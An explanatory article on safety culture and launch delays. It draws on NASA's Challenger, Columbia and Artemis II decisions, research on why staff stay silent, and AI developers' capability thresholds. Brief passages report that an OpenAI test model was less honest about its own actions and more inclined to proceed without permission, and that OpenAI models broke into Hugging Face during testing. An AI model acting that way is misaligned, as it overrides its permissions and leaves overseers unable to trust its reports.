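# Safety culture and the acceptance of delayed launches when risk thresholds are breached in technology companies

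## What are safety culture and risk thresholds, and what would it mean for delay to be normal?

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and beliefs that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as a schedule or a revenue target. The term comes from the nuclear industry, and people in other industries, including AI development, have since adopted it. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, set in advance, above which a launch is not acceptable. If a product exceeds that limit shortly before an announced launch, the company is required to delay, but whether it does so depends largely on its safety culture.

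NASA faced that situation in February 2026. It had announced that Artemis II, its first flight to take astronauts around the Moon since 1972, could lift off as early as 8 February, and the four crew members were already in quarantine. On 2 February, engineers fuelled the rocket to rehearse launch day, and liquid hydrogen leaked from the connection that feeds the main tank. According to Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026), NASA had set its limit for the concentration of leaked hydrogen at 16% after the uncrewed Artemis I mission, which a similar leak had delayed in 2022. The launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, said in remarks carried by Aerospace America that an outside test agency had released hydrogen to find out when it would ignite, and that it would not ignite at 16%.

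When the leak first hit the limit, the team stopped the flow, let the seals warm up and settle back into place, and resumed fuelling. That night, with about five minutes left, the leak jumped again and the computer running the end of the countdown stopped it automatically. Shortly afterwards, NASA gave up the February date (Spaceflight Now, *NASA waves off February launch for Artemis II moon mission*, 2026). NASA (2026) announced that the crew would leave quarantine and that the launch would be no earlier than March. Technicians fitted new seals, and in a second rehearsal later that month, NASA (2026) reported, hydrogen stayed under the allowable limits. The mission left at the start of April, two months late according to Spaceflight Now's *Artemis 2 crew blasts off on historic moon mission* (2026), after engineers had also fixed a problem in the upper stage.

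The software stopped the countdown automatically, so no engineer had to persuade anyone that the leak was bad enough. Managers, however, had to decide whether to move the launch date, and they could have argued for keeping it. The limit Blackwell-Thompson described was a level at which hydrogen had failed to ignite, not the level at which it does ignite. Another organisation with the same sensors and limit could have reconsidered the limit, but NASA replaced the seals.

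### Culture, climate and written rules

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 summary report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before people agreed on its meaning, so the group later wrote a report to define it. *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Safety culture in this sense has two parts, the framework that managers build (policy, staffing, lines of authority and rewards) and how staff respond to it.

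RSSB, the British rail safety body, lists several other definitions in its guide *What is safety culture?*, from "the way we do things around here" to a shared understanding through which people make sense of hazards, and acknowledges that no universal definition exists. The part of safety culture that matters for delayed launches is how an organisation acts when safety conflicts with other goals. The IAEA group wrote that an operator's safety policy should make plain that safety overrides production demands and project schedules if necessary. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies the idea of safety culture to AI developers. It describes Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger shuttle disaster as organisational accidents, and argues that an AI company with a weak safety culture could have one too, for instance because it suppressed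 its employees' concerns.

A safety culture probably needs written rules, but rules alone do not create one. The IAEA group held that good practices are not enough "if applied mechanically". A rule may require the countdown to stop at 16%, for example, but leave open what an engineer does if they suspect that the sensor reads low. The group also expected every operator to respond to its description of a good safety culture with "But this is what we do already", so it added several pages of questions about conduct that an outsider could check. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes a similar recommendation from Edgar Schein, a leading writer on organisational culture, to start by looking for places where behaviour contradicts the stated values, and then find out what drives the behaviour. A company that publishes a launch limit but pays bonuses only for meeting launch dates would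 be an obvious example of such a contradiction.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and refers to what employees say in surveys about the priority their organisation gives to safety. Surveys are inexpensive, but they can make a company's safety culture look stronger or weaker than it is. If a company has never had to postpone anything, its staff may sincerely say that safety comes first because that belief has not been tested. Staff who have just had a bitter argument over a launch may give worse answers, even if the argument ended in a delay.

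### Three kinds of limit

Companies can place a limit on the risk itself, on the abilities of the product, or on the state of its protections.

Limits on risk are common in older industries, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two limits like this. Between them, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

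According to Koessler and colleagues, US rules for rocket launches allow a combined risk of 1 in 10,000 from explosive debris, toxic release and blast, which can be read as 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. Suppose analysts estimate a 1 in 50,000 chance that a rocket breaks up over a town, and expect ten casualties if it does. Multiplying probability by severity gives 10 ÷ 50,000 = 0.0002 expected casualties, twice the limit, so the launch has to wait. If the company then changes the flight path so that the same failure would injure four people, the result falls to 0.00008 and the launch can go ahead.

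But an analyst can also reach 0.00008 by arguing the probability down to 1 in 125,000, without making the rocket any safer. No launch record is long enough to distinguish between the two probabilities. Multiplying also makes a likely small accident and an unlikely large one look equal, and many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill groups of people. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the limits for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

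A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that calls for stronger safeguards before work or release continues. OpenAI has one for cyberattacks, which it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The definition includes no estimate of how many attacks would follow or what they would cost.

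Required levels of safeguards work as a floor where the other two are ceilings. They specify which access limits, monitoring and security controls a company must have before it proceeds. In 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and the text they signed let them draw on any of the three. (Some laws also use the amount of computation that went into training a model. Koessler and colleagues regard that as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look, and too crude to decide a launch.)

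By 2024 the leading AI companies that had published limits had mostly chosen capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues thought the choice understandable, because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating what harm it will cause. Estimating harm is hard because there is little data from past incidents, nobody understands well why models fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. However, capability thresholds are based on what could happen and may ignore how likely it is, so they can be needlessly strict. Thresholds in different fields, such as biology and cyberattacks, may also unintentionally permit quite different amounts of risk.

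They recommended using both. A company should first state how much risk it would accept, then work out which abilities would push the risk past that point, and base its launch decisions mainly on those abilities. The company still relies on an unreliable risk estimate, but it makes the estimate before anyone knows which product it will delay. This helps because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight.

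Koessler and colleagues wrote that, while risk estimates are poor, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, alongside considerations such as whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. This is sensible advice for a single decision, but it is less helpful for making delay routine, because at every launch someone has to argue again for respecting the threshold, against people who have a date to meet. Some of their own suggestions would reduce this problem. For example, crossing the threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might hold a veto.

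### If-then commitments, and what counts as a breach

An if-then commitment requires a company to stop developing or releasing a model that reaches a capability threshold unless specified safeguards are in place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this structure in the policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards fall short.

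Crossing a capability threshold is therefore a breach only if the required safeguards are missing. Missing safeguards are also a breach if nobody can show that the model has not crossed the threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that it was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI justified the launch by saying that it had strengthened the protections accordingly.

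The clause about what nobody can show matters a lot because test results near a limit are seldom clear. The rocket on its new flight path has an estimated 0.00008 expected casualties. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true figure lies between 0.00004 and 0.00016, a range that includes the limit of 0.0001. Nobody can then show whether the launch is within the limit, so it goes ahead if the doubters have to prove danger and waits if those who want to launch have to prove safety.

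OpenAI took the second course with Astra a month before the release. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities from preliminary tests, and that it was pausing internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls. By the definition above, this was a breach in internal use, though not in a launch. Further testing found these capabilities, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating.

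Delaying a launch whenever a dangerous ability cannot be ruled out can hold back harmless products, because no company can rule one out completely and a company with poor tests can rule out almost nothing. A workable commitment therefore has to state beforehand which tests count and how far below the threshold a result must fall. Setting that margin requires a judgment, which test results cannot settle, about how to weigh the risk of holding back a harmless product against the risk of launching a harmful one.

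### Delay, pause, limited release and cancellation

News reports use "delay," "pause," "limited release" and "cancellation" loosely, but the measures differ in cost and in the harm they prevent. A delay moves the launch to a later date, and a pause stops development work. A limited release gives the product only to selected users, and a cancellation means that version never launches.

Reporting on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how easily delay and cancellation are confused. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), from the Associated Press, described a delay, while the headline of AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described a cancellation. The Wall Street Journal's fuller account, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), shows that it was a cancellation, because the company dropped a model it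 had meant to launch by October and turned to the safety of later ones. In tests, the model had been less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more inclined to push ahead without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", which leaves open whether the bar was a limit set beforehand or a judgement made after seeing the results.

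Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, provided an example of a pause in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also called this a delay. Limited release has become common, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as giving some models to selected partners first. OpenAI launched Astra broadly but restricted its strongest functions, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

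Delaying a launch protects users but does not reduce the risks inside the company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave those risks as a reason for slowing its work, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Changing the launch date would not have prevented the break-in, and one of the models involved had never been on sale. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since deactivated that model.

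The cause of a delay matters as much as its form. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 after the US government raised concerns (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). A year earlier, it had postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, in order to test it further (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025), but no test had yet shown that the model exceeded a limit. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern lay behind Anthropic's pause (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). These may all have been good decisions, but they are weak evidence about whether a company obeys its own thresholds, because no threshold forced them.

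### When delay is normal

Delay is normal when a company routinely postpones a launch after a risk threshold is breached, without a fight over the decision or a penalty for the people who made it. The opposite is the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a safety standard so often that doing so comes to seem acceptable.

A company that never delays a launch may build products well within its risk thresholds, or its executives may override every objection. A count of delays doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the useful figure is the share of breaches that led to a delay. Calculating it requires a record of breaches, including those the public never hears about.

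It also matters whether the limit stayed the same. According to Axios, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains the Critical threshold in August 2026, while Astra was approaching that threshold. This was reasonable because most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But when a company changes a limit while a product is close to it, outsiders cannot tell whether the change is a correction or an excuse unless the old limit still applies to that product.

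The IAEA group's questions are still useful for assessing conduct inside an organisation. One, which applies directly to delayed launches, asks whether managers use a safety-related delay in starting up a plant to illustrate that safety comes first. Others ask whether employees who pass on concerns receive rewards and public recognition, and whether anyone's attitude to safety has ever decided a promotion. A company that does these things can answer with names and dates.

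NASA's conduct in February 2026 looks routine by several of these signs. The agency dropped the launch date within hours, and Lori Glaze, a senior official, told reporters that the rehearsal had in many ways been "a tremendous success". NASA had also called off a launch attempt in September 2022 over a leak in the same connection. Two stops for the same fault are weak evidence of a habit, though, and in the rehearsal the first stop was automatic. When a person has to decide, any penalty may come later and be hard to see. An engineer who holds up a launch can keep her job and still find that nobody wants her on the next project, so the evidence has to cover the year after the delay as well as the day of the decision.

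## Why do organisations launch after breaking their own limits?

On 28 January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger with the seals in its booster rockets at about 31°F, just below freezing. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended waiting until the seals reached 53°F. One of the seals failed, hot gas escaped, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. All seven people aboard died.

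In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that over several years NASA and Thiokol had come to see damage to the seals as normal, through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable to the people who made it. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Her account differs from an obvious explanation, that managers knew the danger and put the schedule first.

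### How a limit loosens

The process is a cycle of four steps. Equipment behaves in a way its designers did not predict. Engineers investigate and argue on technical grounds that the behaviour is tolerable. The next flight returns safely. The damage they accepted then becomes the standard for judging the next anomaly, so a slightly worse one looks like a small departure from normal, even if it is far from the original design. Because each review starts from the conclusion of the one before, an organisation can abandon its original standard without anyone deciding to.

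In *System Effects*, a later chapter on both shuttle accidents, Vaughan describes why the warnings did not break this cycle. Some were mixed, because flights with little or no damage followed a bad one and suggested that a fix had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur. Some became so routine that engineers took them as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

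Schedule pressure and what Vaughan calls structural secrecy also kept the cycle going. NASA needed to meet its schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress, so it would stop flights for an obvious threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Structural secrecy meant that senior reviewers, who depended on the project teams for information, mostly heard the teams' conclusion that it was safe to fly, even when nobody hid anything.

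### The O-rings before Challenger

Each of the space shuttle's boosters consisted of stacked steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. Hot gas was never supposed to touch either ring. In *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and Thiokol came to accept that hot gas was reaching the rings.

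In 1977 a pressure test showed that the booster joint opened under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to more senior managers. The Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol's engineers did not believe that the opening would cause significant problems.

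Gas first eroded an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it in the review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and would destroy the shuttle if it failed. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a single failure, but NASA waived the rule for the joint in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Its managers still considered the second ring a backup in all but the worst cases.

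After a flight in February 1984 came back with two eroded O-rings, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. It considered this tolerable because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. Marshall relied on that margin of about 5% when it recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

NASA's leak test was probably making the damage worse. Technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joint, which blew holes in the putty that protected the rubber rings. Hot gas then shot through the holes onto the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints, a related set of seals, rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew about the holes, but they kept the higher pressure because it tested the seals more reliably.

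On a shuttle flight in April 1985, erosion in a nozzle joint reached 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The first O-ring had never sealed, and gas had started to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, the constraint should have stopped flights until someone solved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row, and later told the Commission that it only required him to address the data at each review. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint.

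Five days before Challenger's launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error. It followed a request from Thiokol, where Brian Russell had proposed closing the problem while he and his colleagues were still looking for a fix. Russell told the Commission's chairman that he proposed it because he was asked to.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, argued that the rings had no safety margin. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which rings failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack.

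### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. Cold rubber is slower to spring back and fill a joint as it opens. In Thiokol's tests the year before, an O-ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

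In *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Presidential Commission used testimony to reconstruct a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, said the coldest launch so far, at 53°F a year earlier, had left jet-black soot between the rings. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

NASA's managers disagreed. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a seal on a launch at 75°F. When Boisjoly was pressed to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that they might have to wait until April to meet it.

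Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. When Thiokol rejoined the call and read out its new position, a NASA manager asked for comments, and nobody objected.

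Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". This reversed the burden of proof, so the managers treated a lack of data as a reason to launch. Neither Thiokol nor anyone else could prove that the boosters weren't ready. Even on the flight that killed the crew, five of the six joints between the booster segments held, so an engineer who had claimed that all cold seals fail would have been wrong, as Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly.

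The 53°F limit was also easy to reject because nobody had adopted it beforehand. NASA's launch criteria included no temperature limit for the joints. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued that the boosters were qualified only down to 40°F at best. Mulloy replied that this figure referred to the fuel's average temperature, which one cold night would hardly change.

Later that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, because bad weather at sea would keep ships from recovering the boosters promptly. The weather breached a written but advisory criterion, and Aldrich decided to go ahead. Mulloy did not tell him about the dispute over the seals. The launch director, Gene Thomas, did not know about it either, and testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F figure, though this is easy to say after an accident.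 The weather and seal cases suggest that a written limit at least helps bring a problem to the decision-maker's attention, but that it must be binding to do more than that.

### What 24 safe flights could show

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and managers took this as evidence that it was safe. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for a mature rocket, leaving out the early failures of new designs.

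If the true risk were 1 in 50 per launch, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.98^24, or about 62%, so a programme this dangerous would more often than not have a perfect record after 24 launches. Feynman doubled the failure rate because the shuttle had two boosters. At 1 in 25, the chance of 24 safe flights would still be about 38%.

The record therefore did little to show whether the engineers' view or the managers' was right. Someone who first thought that risks of 1 in 50 and 1 in 100,000 were equally likely should still have given the higher risk a 38% probability after 24 safe flights. With 95% confidence as the standard, NASA would have needed 149 safe flights in a row to rule out a risk of 1 in 50, and about 300,000 to show that the risk was below 1 in 100,000.

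This arithmetic counts each flight only as safe or lost and ignores seal damage, which was much more informative. At the teleconference, the participants compared only the flights with damaged seals, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. The Commission also included the flights without damage. It found that three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above had damaged seals in the joints between segments, compared with all four launches at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the case, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol made this comparison before the launch, although they had all the data they needed.

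### Columbia and the return of the pattern

After the accident, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, gave astronauts a part in launch decisions, began tracking anomalies over time and set up a new safety office. In 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, and its crew. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the heat protection on the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth.

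Foam came off the shuttle's tank on almost every flight, and NASA did not fully understand why, according to the board's findings reproduced in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. The shuttle's designers had expected to replace some heat-resistant tiles after each mission, so when foam damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, engineers classed it as a maintenance problem, and NASA continued to treat it as one. A few days after the Columbia accident, the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and dismissed it as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it". Vaughan, who worked for the Columbia board, notes that engineers had written many memos about Challenger's O-rings, but she found no similar record of concern about the foam. The absence of objections may have meant that normalisation had gone further than it had with the O-rings.

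NASA had carried out many of the Commission's recommendations, but not the most important one about safety oversight. The new safety office had no direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's centres, who were funded by the activities they were supposed to check. The Columbia board called for an independent technical authority instead. Funding rose after Challenger and then fell, while the International Space Station gave NASA new deadlines. The agency cut its safety staff and handed more of their work to contractors, as it had before 1986, and each safe flight made the cuts look more reasonable.

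Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, developed a general model of this kind of drift. In his model, an organisation operates within three boundaries: beyond the first it runs out of money, beyond the second its staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, which moves the organisation away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. People notice costs and workload every day, but they often cannot see how close they are to an accident until one happens.

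In this model, a reform pushes an organisation back from the boundary once, but cost and workload pressures continue. That fits NASA's history better than the idea that people forgot about Challenger, because Congress and the White House set the budgets and goals that helped undo the reforms. The model predicts only the direction of drift, so managers need another way to judge how much room they have left and when to stop. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) includes Challenger among the disasters whose lessons AI developers have yet to learn.

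### Did the managers knowingly trade safety for the schedule?

The philosopher Robert Allinson (1998) rejects Vaughan's account in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book. He argues that she treats people who made choices as parts of a machine, and that calling the launch a "mistake" hides who was responsible. In his account, NASA had alternatives from the start. It chose Thiokol mainly on cost, although its evaluators had ranked the company last of four on design. It later weakened its own safety system, and nobody told the astronauts about the O-rings. The night before the launch, managers overruled every engineer who had spoken and demanded a logically impossible proof.

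The evidence favours Vaughan for the years before the launch. Thiokol's engineers wrote many of the arguments for accepting erosion, and even Boisjoly told the Commission that some of the test results had been "my comfort basis of continuing to fly". Managers also seem unlikely to have knowingly accepted a high risk of disaster to keep to the schedule, since losing a shuttle would delay the programme far longer than waiting for a warmer day.

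Allinson has a stronger case about the night before the launch. The managers had just heard the engineers' objections, and one manager asked the head of engineering to stop thinking like an engineer. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer", although Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. Years of normalisation help to explain why the managers thought the risk was small enough to overrule their staff, but they could still have decided otherwise. Allinson quotes passages in which Vaughan's book treats the accident as inevitable, but in *System Effects* Vaughan writes that both shuttle accidents were preventable.

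The two explanations are compatible, because normalisation makes a risk look smaller and people then need less pressure to accept it. They suggest different remedies, and a company probably needs both. If it only replaces the managers, their successors inherit the loosened standard, which is roughly what happened at NASA, while changing only the procedures leaves nobody accountable for an override.

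### Is this only clear in hindsight?

Another objection, which Vaughan takes seriously, is that any accident makes earlier warnings look obvious. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, and investigators picked out the O-rings because they already knew which part had failed. Managers had to find the fatal problem among many others that looked similar.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on hindsight. In July 1985, six months before Challenger's launch, Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that if the same failure occurred in a joint between segments, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Feynman also looked for the pattern in the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Under its original rule, NASA let an engine run for a given time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack,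 officials stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only blades that broke completely. They then allowed blades to run for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had first found cracks.

More seriously, nobody knows how often organisations loosen a standard without having an accident. Sometimes they are right to do so, because the original limit was too cautious. Researchers mostly study disasters, and Vaughan acknowledges that they know less about organisations that began loosening their standards and then restored them. The theory of normalised deviance therefore explains accidents better than it predicts them, and a looser standard is not in itself proof that the theory applies.

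Engineers need to understand a problem well enough to predict how bad it can get. In 1984 Thiokol's case for flying rested on a calculation that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. When engineers measured 0.171 inches the following year, they had good reason to stop relying on that calculation, even though the shuttle had landed safely. NASA instead attributed the damage to a leak test done at too low a pressure, raised the test pressure and continued to fly.

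## What keeps employees from raising a problem, and managers from hearing it?

Boisjoly and Thompson stayed silent when NASA asked for comments on Thiokol's new position. They still thought the cold was dangerous, but people senior to them had made the decision, so normalisation doesn't explain their silence.

Rosen and Tesser found in a 1970 laboratory experiment that people were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news. They called this the mum effect, from "keeping Mum about Unpleasant Messages". *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) reviews later research, which found the same reluctance in many settings. People who stay quiet may be protecting themselves, sparing the recipient or doing what others around them do.

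### Why people keep quiet

Fear of blame is the most obvious reason people keep quiet about problems. CONFIRM, a project to combine hotel, airline and car-rental booking in one system, lost $125 million in the early 1990s. Sajeev and Crnković recount in *Will They Report It?* that its managers covered up major technical problems and the auditors who discovered the problems said nothing because they feared for their jobs.

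People speak more freely when the fault is someone else's. In a laboratory experiment, Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, found that responsibility for a fault affected people's willingness to report it. They concluded that a client's employees may be more willing to speak up when an outside supplier is to blame. *Reporting bad news on software projects* describes a role-playing experiment in the US and South Korea that gave some participants a chance to shift the blame. According to Sajeev and Crnković, the chance made the Americans significantly more willing to report, but its effect among the Koreans was not statistically significant.

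Loyalty to the team is another reason employees stay silent, though the evidence for it is thinner. Sajeev and Crnković list team solidarity among the causes of silence, but their own experiment did not test it. A report that a product is unsafe also reflects on the colleagues who built it. Safety staff may also depend on those colleagues for information. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies in the US. Many learned what product teams were planning mainly through personal relationships, so someone who opposed one launch could expect to hear less about the next.

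Carrier Management (2014), a trade publication, summarised 14 studies of software and other IT projects. In these studies, many employees put a positive spin on their reports to senior managers, mainly because they had less power than those managers.

Sajeev and Crnković tested how far up a hierarchy people would take a warning. They asked 37 postgraduates on a software course to imagine leading a project with a serious fault that nobody else knew about. The students rated whether they would report it on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 7 (definitely not). The average was 2 for telling their supervisor, but 3.9, almost exactly undecided, for reporting it to someone more senior if the supervisor ignored them. The imagined project leader was about to move to a better job abroad, so fear for their career can hardly explain the hesitation. Deference is a more likely explanation, although the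 sample was small.

A person who raises a problem shortly before a launch disrupts everyone else's plans. One scientist whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had joined a major product three months before its release to help reduce its harms, and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In an experiment by Park, Im and Keil, however, urgency made people more willing to report a problem, because it strengthened their sense that the problem needed reporting. The two findings are compatible, because a deadline makes a fault more pressing, but in a real company colleagues and managers also want to meet the deadline.

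Finally, employees may stay silent because they think speaking up won't change anything. Managers probably find this reason the hardest to detect, because an employee who has given up raising problems looks much like one who has none to raise.

### What a manager's reaction does

Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, is known for her work on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. Psychological safety is narrower than safety culture, because people may feel free to object in a company that launches anyway. It also makes a count of reported problems hard to interpret, since a team that feels safe may report more problems than a frightened team with a worse product.

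Park studied the opposite condition, which he calls a climate of silence, a shared belief that raising problems is pointless or dangerous. He asked students at three American universities to play a software developer who had found a bug that nobody else on the project knew about, and analysed the answers of 250 of them. The story had eight versions, which differed in whether the manager welcomed or rejected bad news, whether the company let employees take part in decisions and had formal ways to send feedback upwards, and whether its top managers resembled the participant in age, gender and ethnicity.

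The manager's attitude had the largest effect on the climate of silence, about 3.5 times that of the company's structure and 2.5 times that of demographic differences. The climate in turn affected willingness to report, which was 0.56 standard deviations lower when the climate was one standard deviation worse, with the other factors in the model held constant.

A worse climate also reduced willingness to report indirectly, in two ways. It made participants feel less responsible for reporting (-0.24), and feeling responsible raised willingness (0.29), which adds -0.24 × 0.29, or about -0.07. It also made them less likely to think that anyone ought to report the bug (-0.23). Thinking so increased their sense of responsibility (0.50) and therefore their willingness, which adds -0.23 × 0.50 × 0.29, or about -0.03. Including the direct effect, the total is about -0.66.

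The finding about managers is more reliable because Park assigned the versions at random. The link between climate and willingness is partly built into the questions, because the same people rated, in the same questionnaire, whether speaking up about the bug would be worth the effort and how likely they were to do it. The results are also not evidence that formal channels hardly matter. The story varied those channels together with how much say employees had in decisions, and a paragraph about a company's structure may be less vivid than one about an unpleasant boss.

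In another of Park's experiments, 155 students imagined discovering a software bug that could either kill radiotherapy patients or bankrupt investors. When the bug would affect 99% of the people exposed to it, their willingness to report it averaged 6.3 out of 7 for deaths and 5.9 for bankruptcies. When it would affect one person in a billion, the averages fell to 5.1 and 4.7. Students who described their moral views as stronger were more willing to report the bug, but those who described themselves as more willing to talk to people in general were not. Hiring outspoken people may therefore do little to get problems reported.

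These averages are high, but it is easier to say in a questionnaire that you would speak up than to do it. The experiments are better at showing what makes people more or less willing to speak up than at predicting how many would do so in a real company. Some of the theory behind them is also uncertain. It assumes that people who see a serious risk think someone should report it, then feel responsible for doing so, and then speak up. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated a 2001 experiment almost exactly and confirmed that people who think a problem should be reported feel more responsible for reporting it. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the reverse of the original result. People who saw more risk were also not necessarily more likely to think the problem should be reported.

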